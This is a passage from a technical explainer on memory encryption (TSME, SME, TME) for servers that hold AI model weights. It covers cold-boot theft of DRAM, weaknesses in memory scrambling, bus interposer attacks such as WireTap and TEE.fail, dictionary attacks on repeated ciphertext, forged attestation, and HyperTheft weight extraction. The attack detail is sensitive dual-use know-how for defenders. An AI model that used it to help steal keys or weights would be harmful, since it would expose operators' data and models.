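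None of these states depends on TSME, for which the firmware has its own switch. The supported way to read TSME on Linux is a file called `tsme_status`, provided by the driver for AMD's security processor:

```
cat /sys/bus/pci/drivers/ccp/*/tsme_status
```

A 1 in the file means that TSME is active, and a 0 means that it isn't. The command `fwupdmgr security`, part of the Linux firmware tool fwupd, lists the same result as "Encrypted RAM". A missing file doesn't mean that TSME is off, because the kernel may be too old or the processor may not report its state this way. In that case, the server's maker should be able to explain how to check.

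| Check | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| CPUID 0x8000001f, EAX bit 0 | The processor supports SME |
| Register 0xC0010010, bit 23 | The firmware allows the kernel to use SME |
| Kernel log reports SME as active | The kernel is marking its pages for encryption |
| `tsme_status` is 1 | The engine encrypts all memory, whatever the kernel does |

Cloudflare's *Securing Memory at EPYC Scale* (2020) shows how easily the two are confused. The company, which runs a large network of web servers, wanted protection in case someone stole a machine. Its engineers chose TSME, set the firmware option, and built the kernel with `CONFIG_AMD_MEM_ENCRYPT=y`. After a restart they looked for this line in the kernel log:

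```
AMD Secure Memory Encryption (SME) active
```

Cloudflare's check found a line that the kernel prints when it sets the C-bit itself, so the check confirmed that SME was on. It did not confirm TSME, because the line would have looked the same if the firmware had ignored the TSME setting, though the memory was encrypted either way. SME must have been switched on by a kernel build default or a boot option that Cloudflare's post does not list.

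This check can cause both false alarms and false reassurance. On a server with TSME on and SME off, the line never appears, and the operator may waste a day looking for a fault. On a server where TSME has failed and SME is encrypting memory instead, the line appears as expected, but the memory goes back to plaintext if someone reinstalls Linux without the boot option. TSME doesn't need the kernel build option. Linux's developers evidently encountered machines with both features on, because since 2022 the kernel has logged a notice that SME is unnecessary when TSME is active.

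### The Ryzen update that disabled TSME

The firmware update that disabled TSME in 2026 affected AMD's consumer Ryzen processors, not its EPYC server line. Ben Kilpatrick, a Linux hobbyist, discovered the problem in April after installing a new operating system on a PC with a Ryzen 7 9700X. According to TechSpot, he ran fwupd's security check and got the result "encrypted RAM: not supported", although TSME was still enabled in the firmware menu. The tool's history showed that the machine had passed before.

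Kilpatrick took the problem to MSI, the maker of his motherboard. Its engineers traced the change to version 1.2.7.0 of AGESA, the start-up code that AMD supplies and motherboard makers build into their firmware. Consumer chips reported TSME as supported under an older version but unsupported under 1.2.7.0. The business-oriented Ryzen PRO chips kept TSME under every version tested.

The engineers then tested a PRO chip, the Ryzen 9945, and a consumer chip, the 9800X3D, in the same ASUS board with the same settings. `tsme_status` was 1 with the PRO chip and 0 with the consumer chip. In the start-up code's output, an internal flag named DfIsTsmeEnabled was true for the PRO chip and for EPYC processors, but false for the consumer chip even with TSME set to "enabled" in the menu.

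AMD explained little. Two of its engineers first suggested toggling the setting or asking the motherboard maker. When Kilpatrick later asked whether the limit was in the silicon or was a firmware policy, one of them replied that he had no more information to share. In a separate email, AMD described TSME as a feature of PRO processors only. But one of the same engineers had written in 2020 that a consumer Ryzen 3700X "should support TSME", and *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the feature had worked on consumer chips for years.

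AMD had never advertised TSME for these chips and may never have tested it on them, so HWCooling's *AMD Re-Enables RAM Encryption on Ryzen CPUs Following Criticism* argues that buyers had lost nothing they were promised. That is a fair point about what AMD owed its customers, but it does not excuse a menu that accepts a setting the firmware then ignores without warning the owner.

On June 19, AMD promised to restore TSME through an update in July (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*). Before that update, ASUS had restored the feature by June 25 in a test version of its firmware, numbered 2401, with AGESA 1.3.0.1b (Khan, 2026, *ASUS Quietly Rolls Out New BIOS Patch That Restores TSME*). Khan gives the version that caused the problem as 1.2.0.7, probably a slip for 1.2.7.0. Final releases were still pending on June 25 (Uko, 2026, *ASUS beta BIOS updates restore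 Ryzen 9000 memory encryption*).

The July update arrived. ASRock, another motherboard maker, released new firmware for about fifty models between July 7 and July 29, and the notes for each list TSME support on Ryzen 9000 processors. Coverage still depends on the board. In September, ASRock released firmware for one small model, the X600M-STX R2.0, with the slightly older AGESA 1.3.0.1a, and didn't mention TSME. The July notes don't list support for earlier consumer generations, and HWCooling expects the feature to remain unofficial, with no guarantee that future consumer chips will have it. Someone who keeps model weights on a Ryzen workstation should check `tsme_status` after updating, or buy a PRO chip.

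EPYC servers were not affected in this episode, but they also run start-up code from AMD that the server maker packages and updates. A similar change to that code would not show in the menu either, so reading one file after each update is an easy precaution.

### Devices and crash dumps under SME

SME has caused compatibility problems that TSME avoids, mostly with devices whose DMA addresses are too short to include the C-bit. If the IOMMU is not translating addresses for such a device, Linux falls back on bounce buffers in a reserved area of unencrypted memory, which is 64 MB by default. The device reads or writes there, and the processor copies the data to or from its encrypted location.

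Bounce buffers slow transfers and limit each one to 256 KB. They also leave the data passing through them in DRAM as plaintext, including any model weights being sent to a GPU. Some GPU software cannot use bounce buffers because it requires the processor and the GPU to work on the same memory at the same time, rather than on separate copies.

In 2019, Linux's developers made the kernel turn on IOMMU translation by default when SME is active. Setting `iommu=pt` on the kernel command line overrides that default, and many guides to setting up GPU servers recommend that option. In 2021, the developers stopped enabling SME by default in new kernel builds, citing machines with the IOMMU disabled, drivers that handled DMA incorrectly, and a family of AMD integrated graphics chips that did not work with SME. An operator who has to use SME should leave IOMMU translation on and test every type of GPU,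 network card and disk controller under load before relying on the server.

SME can also cause problems with crash dumps. When Linux crashes, it can start a second, small kernel from a reserved area of memory to save the first kernel's memory for diagnosis. The encryption key stays the same because the processor doesn't reset in between, but the second kernel must also have SME active, or it will read the first kernel's encrypted pages as ciphertext. Linux has supported this since late 2018. For about a year after that, a bug caused the lowest 640 KB of memory to be saved as ciphertext, which could make the whole dump unusable. The fix was to keep the second kernel out of the lowest 1 MB.

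An administrator can test crash dumps by crashing a spare machine on purpose and opening the dump. A readable dump is plaintext, so it needs its own encrypted disk. With TME or TSME, the second kernel, which writes the dump, needs no special support because the encryption engine decrypts its reads like any others.

Memory encryption can make logs kept in DRAM unreadable after a restart. Linux's `ramoops` feature, for example, writes the kernel's last messages to a fixed place in memory and reads them back after the machine restarts. If the processor makes a new key at that restart, as it normally does under TME and TSME, the old messages decrypt to garbage. Servers that use memory encryption should send such logs to a disk or over the network instead.

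## Cold-boot attacks and stolen memory modules

In a cold-boot attack, the attacker copies a server's memory just after the power goes off. This works because DRAM cells lose their charge slowly.

### Why DRAM keeps data without power

Each DRAM cell stores data as charge on a tiny capacitor, which the memory controller refreshes many times a second to prevent data loss. The refresh interval must be short enough for the leakiest cell at the highest permitted temperature, but most cells hold their charge far longer. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen et al., 2008) showed that most modules kept much of their data for thousands of refresh intervals without power.

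A cell that has lost its charge reads as 0 or 1, depending on how the manufacturer wired it. Random data matches that value half the time, so fully decayed memory differs from the original in about 50% of its bits, and an error rate of 50% in the experiments below means that none of the original data survived.

Cooling slows the decay because the leakage current grows exponentially with temperature. Halderman and colleagues measured the decay on six PCs made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a known pattern, cut the power, and counted the wrong bits after restoring it. They reported total loss after 2.5 to 35 seconds at normal operating temperatures. The upper figure looks low, because in their own results only 41% of the oldest machine's bits were wrong after a minute.

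Spraying the chips with an upside-down can of air duster cooled them to about −50 °C. The memory in one 2006 laptop lost all its data after 40 seconds without power at its normal temperature, but only 0.025% of its bits were wrong after the same time when cooled. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, a module had 0.17% of its bits wrong.

### Restarting the server or moving its modules

The simplest way to read the leftover data is to restart the same machine from a USB stick with a small program that copies memory before anything overwrites it. The power is off only for a moment, or not at all, so the attacker doesn't need to cool the memory. Firmware can hinder this by requiring a password or clearing memory at startup. Kicksecure's *Cold Boot Attack Defense* notes that researchers bypassed the memory clearing in 2018 by rewriting the chip that holds the firmware's settings.

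Servers are poor targets for this method because they use ECC memory, which stores extra bits so that the controller can detect and repair errors. Reading ECC memory before anything has been written to it after power-on causes errors, so the firmware overwrites all of it at startup, usually with zeros. The firmware company 3mdeb ran into this on a Supermicro server board. According to its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests*, it could measure only changes from one to zero.

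The other method is to pull the modules out and read them in a machine the attacker controls. This avoids every defense in the owner's firmware, but the modules lose power during the move, so some bits can decay. ECC does not prevent this attack, and Halderman and colleagues pointed out that it could even help the thief by repairing some of the decayed bits. The modules in most large servers don't work in desktop boards, so the thief would need a server board with firmware altered to skip clearing the memory.

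An attacker can also preserve the data during the move with external power instead of cooling. In *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs* (2023), Jiang, Wang and colleagues attached an external power supply to DDR4 laptop modules before unplugging them at room temperature. Between 12% and 76% of the data survived, depending on the brand. They also reported a 94% recovery rate, but they achieved it by storing the test data only in positions they already knew would survive, and a thief cannot control where a victim's server stores its weights.

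### Tests on DDR4 and DDR5

The most useful recent measurements also come from 3mdeb, which wanted to know how long someone should stay with a computer after switching it off. *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024) describes the test program, which runs without an operating system, fills memory with a pseudorandom pattern, and compares the contents with that pattern after a power cut. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) extended the tests to two laptops and two desktops, with three modules for each and two ways of switching off. The rooms were at 18–20 °C, and nobody cooled the modules.

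These are some of the results after an abrupt power cut:

| Module | Machine | Wrong bits when power returned at once | Wrong bits later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston DDR4, 4 GB | Desktop | 0.08% | 6% at 10 s, 46% at 60 s, 49.5% at 120 s |
| Kingston DDR4, 8 GB | Desktop | 50% | – |
| Apacer DDR4, 4 GB | Laptop | 8% | 34% at 1 s, 49.9% at 3 s |
| DDR5, 16 GB | Laptop | 43% | 49.8% at 1 s |
| Three DDR5 modules | Desktop | 50% | – |

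The two Kingston modules are from the same product family and ran in the same machine, but one held data for up to two minutes and the other lost it immediately, so a buyer can't predict retention from the brand or the DDR generation. 3mdeb concluded that most modules hold nothing useful after 10 seconds, but it recommends waiting two minutes unless the owner has tested the exact setup.

3mdeb ran each series only once and did not test several copies of the same module. Its results also apply to modules at room temperature, whereas a prepared thief would cool them with spray. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, tested the effect of cooling on five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules. At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within 3 seconds. At about −25 °C, they kept 90–99% of their charge during a move that took about 5 seconds.

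### Why scrambling is not encryption

A thief who moves a modern module also has to undo the scrambling of its data. Since the DDR3 generation, Intel's memory controllers have combined data with a pseudorandom stream before writing it to DRAM. The main purpose is to limit the electrical noise and current surges that occur when long runs of equal bits make many wires switch together. Intel has also advertised scrambling as a security feature. Yitbarek and colleagues quote a datasheet according to which the scrambler serves to "encrypt/protect the contents of memory".

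Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016), in *Lest we forget*, showed how little protection it gave on DDR3. If P is the data and K₀ is the stream on the victim's machine, the module holds P ⊕ K₀. The thief's machine applies its own stream, K₁, when it reads the module, so the thief gets:

```
I = P ⊕ K₀ ⊕ K₁
```

Both streams come from a linear-feedback shift register, a simple circuit that computes each new bit by XORing some of the earlier ones. On these processors, K₀ ⊕ K₁ repeats every 64 bytes, so someone who knows any 64 bytes of the original data on a memory channel can calculate the repeating pattern and remove it from the whole channel. Bauer and colleagues used the mathematical relationships within the stream to reduce the requirement to 25 bytes of known data, which are easy to find because memory contains many zeros.

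Intel's DDR4 scrambler was better than its DDR3 one. On the 2015 Skylake processors, Yitbarek and colleagues found 4,096 separate 64-byte keys per channel, up from 16 on DDR3, and the combined stream no longer reduced to one pattern. But a line of zeros is still stored as the key itself, because 0 ⊕ K = K. The keys also obey fixed relations between their bytes, so a program can find them in a memory dump. Less than 16 MB of the dump was enough to find all the keys, even on a busy machine.

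The team then moved a frozen module to a second computer and recovered the key to an encrypted disk. They estimated that searching 8 GB would take just over 21 hours on one eight-core processor.

With 8 GB on one channel, each of the 4,096 keys covers about 33,000 cache lines, so a thief who identifies one line of zeros can decode every line that shares its key. AES-XTS has no shared keystream, so knowing that an encrypted line contains zeros reveals nothing about any other line.

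Researchers have tried to strengthen scrambling without the overhead of a real cipher. Kumar, Nanote and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LFSR-based Scrambling to Mitigate Stencil Attack on Main Memory*, make the circuit depend on the address and claim security comparable to AES. Their evidence is largely that the scrambled data passes statistical tests and looks random in pictures. The earlier scramblers failed because someone who knew part of the data could work out the rest, and these results don't establish that the new design prevents this.

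### The missing tests on DDR5 server modules

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on DDR5 server memory, which would involve cooling an ECC module, moving it to another machine and descrambling its contents. The cold-boot passage in *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, mentions none. Kumar and colleagues experimented on DDR3 and discussed DDR4 and DDR5 only in principle.

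3mdeb's desktop DDR5 result is also weak evidence of safety. 3mdeb turned TME off for that test because a new key would have made intact data look decayed. A new scrambler stream would have the same effect, and Bauer and colleagues found that the stream can change when a machine starts from a powered-off state. 3mdeb doesn't say in its posts whether the scrambler was on. Its DDR4 desktop must have kept the same stream or used none, because the data read back from one module was almost intact. No module on the DDR5 desktop gave a similar result, so the 50% error rate might come from the scrambler as well as from decay.

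*Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) describes newer modules as less vulnerable than DDR2 to attacks that move them to another machine. But Yitbarek and colleagues expected the attack to remain possible, because manufacturers can't shrink the capacitors much further without making memory unreliable or requiring far more frequent refreshes. Operators should assume that a cooled DDR5 server module keeps its data long enough for an attacker to steal it.

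### What a thief gets from an encrypted module

With TME or SME on, the thief can do everything described so far and still fail. The cells keep their charge, and the second machine reads them correctly, but they contain AES ciphertext. AMD states that the SME key comes from a random number generator on the chip, sits in dedicated registers, and never leaves the chip unencrypted. Taking the whole server doesn't normally help, because the key disappears with the power. (Memory inside a processor can also hold data briefly after power loss, which the section on processor keys covers.)

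Encryption also makes decay more damaging to the thief. If 1% of the bits have flipped, a 16-byte block has about 1.3 wrong bits on average. If the block holds eight plaintext bfloat16 weights, most of them are still correct. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a small weight into an enormous one, which the thief can spot and set to zero. A little further training would probably repair much of the remaining damage.

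Plaintext keys are even easier to repair. Encryption software usually keeps an expanded form of the AES key in memory, and each part of it can be calculated from other parts. Halderman and colleagues used this redundancy to reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds, even when 10% of its bits had decayed.

If the block is encrypted, a single wrong bit turns all 16 bytes into garbage on decryption. Even someone who had the key would get back only the blocks without any errors. With 1% of bits flipped, that share is 0.99^128, or about 28%:

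| Bits flipped | Average wrong bits per block | Plaintext bfloat16 weights intact | Encrypted blocks intact, for someone with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 98% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 85% | 28% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 44% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 12.8 | 19% | About 1 in 700,000 |

These figures assume that errors fall at random, and the 28% is not a hard limit. Someone with the key could try every one-bit and two-bit correction to a damaged block, 8,256 in all, and keep the one that decrypts to plausible weights. A wrong correction would decrypt to eight random numbers, which almost never look like trained weights. This would raise the share of recovered blocks to about 86%, and for a 140 GB model the decryption would take roughly a day on one modern processor core. Decay therefore adds little to the protection. Without the key, a thief could not decrypt even a perfect copy of the ciphertext.

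### When the key comes back

That argument depends on the processor losing or replacing the key before the attacker can use it. If the processor kept the same key after a restart, the attacker could boot from a USB stick, and the encryption engine would decrypt the leftover data for the attacker's program as it does for any other. Intel and AMD normally prevent this by generating a new key at each boot.

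An operator can test whether a server's memory encryption key changes on restart by writing a known pattern to a reserved part of memory, restarting through the firmware, and reading it back. The pattern should come back as garbage. If it is unchanged, the key has survived or the memory was never encrypted. Zeros show only that the firmware cleared the memory, which also defeats a cold-boot attack as long as the modules stay in the machine.

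Standby is an exception because the modules keep refreshing themselves while most of the processor is off, so the processor has to save its key and restore it on waking. A thief who takes only the modules still gets ciphertext, but one who takes the sleeping machine without cutting its power can wake it, which restores the key. Only the login screen and the rest of the software then protect the data.

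Keeping the key through standby also allows an attack that *SecDDR* (2022) describes. The attacker freezes a module while the machine sleeps, saves its contents, and restores them after a later sleep. With TME, which has no freshness protection, the old ciphertext would decrypt correctly and the server would resume from stale data. After an ordinary restart, it would decrypt to garbage. AI servers have little reason to sleep, so operators should disable standby in the firmware.

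Non-volatile memory modules (NVDIMMs) keep their contents without power, for example by copying their DRAM to flash chips when the power fails. A thief can therefore remove a module without cooling it and read the data much later, with no decayed bits. AMD (2016) listed the theft of these modules among the attacks that its memory encryption defends against, and Cloudflare named it as a threat to data in memory.

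Encryption under a key that changes at every boot protects the data on a stolen NVDIMM, but the owner can't read the data after a restart either, and people buy NVDIMMs to keep data across restarts. On Intel, TME-MK solves this by letting the owner supply the key, which the owner then has to store. A separate key server is safer than an unencrypted disk in the same server, because a thief who takes that server gets both the key and the module. On AMD, software can't supply the SME key, so the owner would have to leave the NVDIMM's pages out of SME and encrypt the data in software.

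### Where theft is likely

A thief in a guarded data center has to get past the guards, open a running server, and cool and remove the modules within seconds of cutting the power. The server's disappearance from the network would normally raise an alarm. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers built the Battering RAM device, names maintenance staff as one way for an attacker to reach a motherboard. Maintenance staff are also the most likely people to steal modules, because they already have permission to open the server.

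A thief who stole one memory module would not get the whole model. Henke (2020), in *Attack on DDR4 Memory Scrambling*, explains that systems with several memory channels switch to another channel after each 64-byte block. If a server spreads 2 TB of memory evenly over 32 modules, each module holds about 3% of the weights in scattered pieces, and a complete copy requires all 32. A disk key is a better target because its 32 bytes can fit on a single module. If memory held only one copy of the key, a module taken at random would have about a 1-in-32 chance of containing it.

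Modules are much easier to steal in transport, at a repair shop or after disposal, but by then ordinary DRAM has lost its data. Even the most retentive module 3mdeb tested had lost almost everything after two minutes without power, and shipping takes days. Disks and NVDIMMs keep their data without power, so they need to be encrypted or destroyed before they leave the building.

Repairs inside the data center are riskier because the technician is there when the power goes off. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the case closed for at least two minutes after cutting the power and by having a second person present when a technician opens a running server.

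The risk is highest at sites without guards, such as a cabinet in a shared building or a small branch office, where a thief may have time to open a running server and cool all of its modules before cutting the power. *Use Models*, by the confidential-computing company enclaive, recommends full memory encryption for small or remote data centers with limited physical security.

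## Devices that listen on the memory bus

A stolen module holds the contents of memory at a single moment, whereas an interposer can record what the processor reads and writes while the server runs. A passive interposer only copies the signals, so the server keeps working normally.

### What a listener sees with and without encryption

Without memory encryption, the recording contains the data, obscured only by scrambling that is easy to undo. The weights of a 140 GB model cross the bus when the server loads them into host memory and again when it copies them to the GPUs. One device records only part of this traffic, because processors spread neighboring cache lines over all their memory channels. Chuang and colleagues could watch one channel at a time on Intel machines that needed at least 16. With 16 channels, a single load would give the listener about 9 GB of the model in scattered 64-byte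 pieces, along with any passwords, disk keys or user text that crossed the same channel.

Storing the recording is also difficult. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a common type of DDR4 module carries up to 17.88 GiB of data per second, plus 4.47 GiB of addresses and commands. At full speed, the data alone would fill 64 GiB of analyzer storage in under four seconds, so the attacker has to know when to start recording.

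| On the bus | Without encryption | With TME or SME |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Address, and whether it is a read or a write | Readable | Readable |
| Timing | Visible | Visible |
| A line returning to an earlier value | Visible | Visible, as repeated ciphertext |

Addresses stay readable because the DRAM chips need them to find the data. Encrypting the addresses would require decryption logic in the memory chips, which Lee and colleagues considered expensive.

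The processor's caches hide some of the traffic, because accesses served from a cache never reach the bus. A program that keeps reusing a small amount of data can run for a long time without producing any bus traffic for the device to record.

### MemBuster and the unencrypted addresses

In 2020, Lee and colleagues presented MemBuster, an attack that used only the addresses. It targeted the original version of SGX, whose protected regions are called enclaves. SGX's encryption changed with every write, so ciphertexts did not repeat and recording the data would have been of little use.

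Addresses can still reveal a secret if the secret determines which memory a program reads next. Lee and colleagues attacked two programs, Hunspell and Memcached. Hunspell is a spell checker that looks up each word of a document in a dictionary held in memory, so the addresses it reads depend on the words. Memcached stores records and finds them by name. The researchers prepared the address patterns for known inputs, compared them with the addresses recorded from the bus, and recovered most of the sensitive data from a single run.

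The attackers relied heavily on software. They knew which program was running, controlled the operating system, and installed a modified SGX driver so that more of the useful accesses reached the bus. One suitable analyzer cost $170,000 to buy, and others rented for $6,500 to $8,000 a month.

Model weights are a poor target for this attack. An ordinary neural network layer reads all its weights in a fixed order, whatever their values, so the addresses might reveal the layer's size but not the weights themselves. Users' text is more exposed, because a language model begins by fetching one row of a table for each word or word fragment in the prompt. If the host processor did this lookup, a listener who knew where the table was could in principle work out the prompt, much as MemBuster worked out Hunspell's words. On most AI servers, the GPU does this lookup in its own memory, which a device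 on the DIMMs can't monitor.

### The dictionary attack

Under AES-XTS, ciphertexts do repeat, and a listener can sometimes use this to read data without the key. The argument goes as follows:

1. The same value at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext.
2. The secret can take only a few values.
3. The attacker knows the address where the program stores it.
4. The attacker has already recorded the ciphertext of each possible value at that address and knows which is which.
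5. Therefore, the next ciphertext at that address reveals the secret.

Suppose a program stores a number from 0 to 3 at address 3000, and always begins by counting through the four values in order. The attacker records the first four writes and gets this dictionary (the ciphertexts are invented, and only the first four bytes appear):

| Value at address 3000 | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | a4 17 c0 5d |
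| 1 | 3b e2 78 06 |
| 2 | f0 5c 91 ea |
| 3 | 68 0d b3 47 |

Later the program writes a secret number to address 3000, and the bus carries f0 5c 91 ea. The attacker looks up these bytes in the dictionary and learns that the secret is 2. The attacker has not broken AES and still cannot decrypt anything else. The dictionary works only for address 3000, and only until the server restarts with a new key.

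Even without step 4, an attacker may learn something. If one ciphertext appears 95% of the time, it probably stands for the program's usual value. The surrounding data also matters, because AES encrypts 16 bytes together. A one-byte secret beside 15 bytes that never change has at most 256 possible ciphertexts. If a counter in the same block changes with every write, the ciphertext doesn't repeat and the attack fails.

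### Why signing keys leak and weights mostly don't

The weakness is in the calculations that use a private key, because they often handle it in small pieces. The whole key seems to fail step 2, since 256 random bits have far too many possible values for a dictionary.

Many digital signatures use elliptic curves, where multiplying a point P by a secret number k is easy but recovering k from the result is meant to be infeasible. To save time, programs often prepare a table of small multiples of P, then use a few bits of k at a time to select entries. With four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 selections. Careful programmers make the code read every entry at each step, so that the addresses don't depend on k. But the ciphertext of the selected entry is still one of only 16. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries, matched the selected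 entries against them, and so recovered k a few bits at a time.

In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the program picks a new k for every signature, but a single k is enough to reveal the permanent private key d. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, that satisfy

```
s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·d)  mod n
```

where h is computed from the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can solve for the key:

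```
d = r⁻¹ · (s·k − h)  mod n
```

This is why Chuang and colleagues could obtain one of Intel's keys by watching a single signing operation.

Building such a dictionary for model weights is impractical. A 16-byte block holds eight bfloat16 weights. Even if the attacker could predict six of the 16 bits in every weight, the block would have 2^80 (about 10^24) possible values. To build the dictionary, the attacker would have to make the server write every one of those values at that address, which would take almost 40 million years at a billion writes per second. The attacker would need a separate dictionary for each of the nearly nine billion blocks in a 140 GB model.

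| | Piece of k in a signature | Block of eight weights |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 16 | About 2^80 |
| Can the attacker list them in advance? | Yes, from public data | No |
| How often does the server write it? | At every signature | Typically once per load |
| What does one match reveal? | 4 of 256 bits | 16 bytes of 140 GB |

Compressing the model to four bits per weight makes little difference, because a block then holds 32 weights instead of eight. Optimizer state crosses the bus at every training step, so a listening device can record more data, but the values are normally new each time.

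Blocks of zeros are an exception. Linux usually clears a page before giving it to a program. If those zeros reach DRAM and the program then loads weights into the page, any block that is still all zeros keeps the same ciphertext. If the developers had removed many of the model's weights, a listener could locate some of the blocks of zeros left behind. This would reveal part of the model's structure, but not the remaining weights.

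A disk key is somewhere in between. It rarely changes and is random, so an attacker can't build a dictionary of whole keys, and the AES instructions in modern processors don't use lookup tables in memory. The keys most at risk are those a server uses for signing, such as the ones that prove its identity to web browsers or to administrators logging in.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Two attacks published in October 2025, both involving researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that recording ciphertext no longer required a large budget. WireTap targeted the newer, server version of SGX on Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4 memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, anyone could build the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the team slowed the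 bus to 1,333 million transfers per second. The researchers also controlled the software around the enclave and flushed the caches to force the enclave's data onto the bus.

The WireTap researchers obtained the machine's attestation key in under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with the key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without SGX's protection.

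TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the method to DDR5, again for under $1,000. They attacked 5th-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 generation, and Intel's announcement also lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. The attack required even more control over the software. Besides steering data onto the right channel, they flushed the caches and paused the victim at chosen moments to tell which step of the calculation each part of the recording came from.

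| Attack | Target | Equipment | Control over software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemBuster (2020) | Original SGX, DDR4 | $170,000, or from $6,500 a month | Operating system and SGX driver | Most of the sensitive data in two programs |
| WireTap (2025) | Server SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Software around the enclave | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Modified kernel | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a VM on AMD |

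De Meulemeester and colleagues note that earlier low-cost DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory bus, which made them easier to notice. If a server's memory runs slower after an unexplained restart, the operator has reason to open the case and look for one.

### Ciphertext hiding on AMD

On earlier AMD processors, a malicious hypervisor could carry out attacks on repeated ciphertext in software alone, by reading a confidential VM's ciphertext and watching it change. Ciphertext hiding prevents this on Zen 5 EPYC processors.

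Ciphertext hiding works inside the processor and does not change what goes to the DIMMs. Chuang and colleagues therefore used their interposer on a Zen 5 machine with the feature and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential VM. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, meaning it was written so that its timing and memory addresses would not depend on the key. The Hacker News (2025), reporting on TEE.fail, quotes the team as saying that nobody had previously extracted keys from SEV-SNP with this protection. Ciphertext hiding doesn't help against a device on the bus, but it is still worth having against software attacks, which don't require physical access to the machine.

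### Forged attestation for GPU workloads

For an owner who sends model weights to a rented server, the stolen attestation keys are more dangerous than the recording, because the owner releases the decryption key after receiving a valid attestation statement, which an attacker can forge with those keys.

On Intel, attestation depends on the Provisioning Certification Key, which is held by a small Intel-signed enclave. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation statements for both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce valid statements for software running without protection. The forged statements can also be produced on a different machine from the compromised one.

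NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing also produce attestation statements. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine statement from a GPU in a different computer as if the GPU were their own, so they did not need to forge one. They targeted dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications under TDX, and two services that rely on it. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code, and the other is a front end for a language model. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation check while the workloads ran entirely outside the protected environment.

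An attacker who sent a forged statement to the owner of a valuable model would not have to recover the weights from the memory bus, because the owner's software would check the statement, accept it, and send the decryption key.

Better protection for the attestation keys would not prevent every attack. In another test, on the Secret blockchain network, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from the application's enclave without attacking the attestation system. They used that key to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share.

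### HyperTheft and model weights

None of these bus attacks recovered model weights from ciphertext. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports stealing weights from ciphertext, but its method generates new weights that let another, often simpler, model do the same task, rather than recovering the victim's actual weights.

The leak comes from the numbers a model calculates as it runs. Running the model does not rewrite its weights, which are already in memory, but each layer writes its outputs, and some of these repeat. ReLU, a function often used between layers, turns every negative number into zero, so the same address may receive zero twice in a row. For each address, the attacker records whether each new ciphertext matches the last one. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to turn this record into working weights, using models they had trained themselves as examples.

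The attacker never queries the victim's model. On two-class tasks, where guessing would score 50%, the generated models scored 77–97%, compared with 90–98% for the originals. On a ten-class image task, a single generated model scored 68–73%, while a vote among 21 generated models scored 91–94%, about as well as the original.

The attacker in these experiments could observe memory much better than a bus listener could. Yuan and colleagues assumed a malicious host that could read the ciphertext of memory writes in software. They simulated the recordings for the models whose full weights they imitated, because their preferred attack tool didn't work with AMD's latest firmware. They generated only the attention layers of the larger vision transformers and treated the rest of each model as public.

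They also stated that an attacker could collect the ciphertext from the memory bus, but did not try it. The work they cited in support, Lee and colleagues' MemBuster, recorded addresses, not ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail have since shown that an attacker can record the ciphertext. The recording would still have large gaps, because a layer's outputs can change many times in the cache before any of them reach DRAM, and a device on one channel misses most of those that do.

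Yuan and colleagues report that their method still performs well when 63 of every 64 writes are missing. This result may not apply to an attacker with one channel out of 16, because the researchers modeled a software tool that misses writes periodically. A cache tends to hide the rapid rewrites of the same address that the method depends on. Without an experiment on real bus traffic, nobody can say how much of that performance would remain.

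The attack seems to pose little danger to large language models on GPU servers, because the GPUs write most intermediate results to their own memory rather than to the DIMMs. These models are also far larger than any that Yuan and colleagues attacked, and they produce open-ended text instead of choosing among a few labels. The attack is more relevant to a small classifier that runs entirely on the host processor in a confidential VM.

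### What carries over to plain TME and SME

The dictionary attack works the same way against plain TME and SME because their ciphertexts also repeat. However, the attacker's situation is very different.

The researchers relied on their control of the operating system at almost every step. On a server with plain TME or SME, only an intruder without that control needs an interposer, and that intruder would face several problems that the researchers avoided:

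- The secret may never cross the observed channel. On a machine with 16 channels, a given cache line has about a 1-in-16 chance of using the right one.
- Signing a message uses little memory, so the whole calculation may finish in the cache.
- The attacker can't pause the program and has to work out from the traffic alone which addresses matter.
- Installing the device usually means shutting the server down, which its owner may notice.

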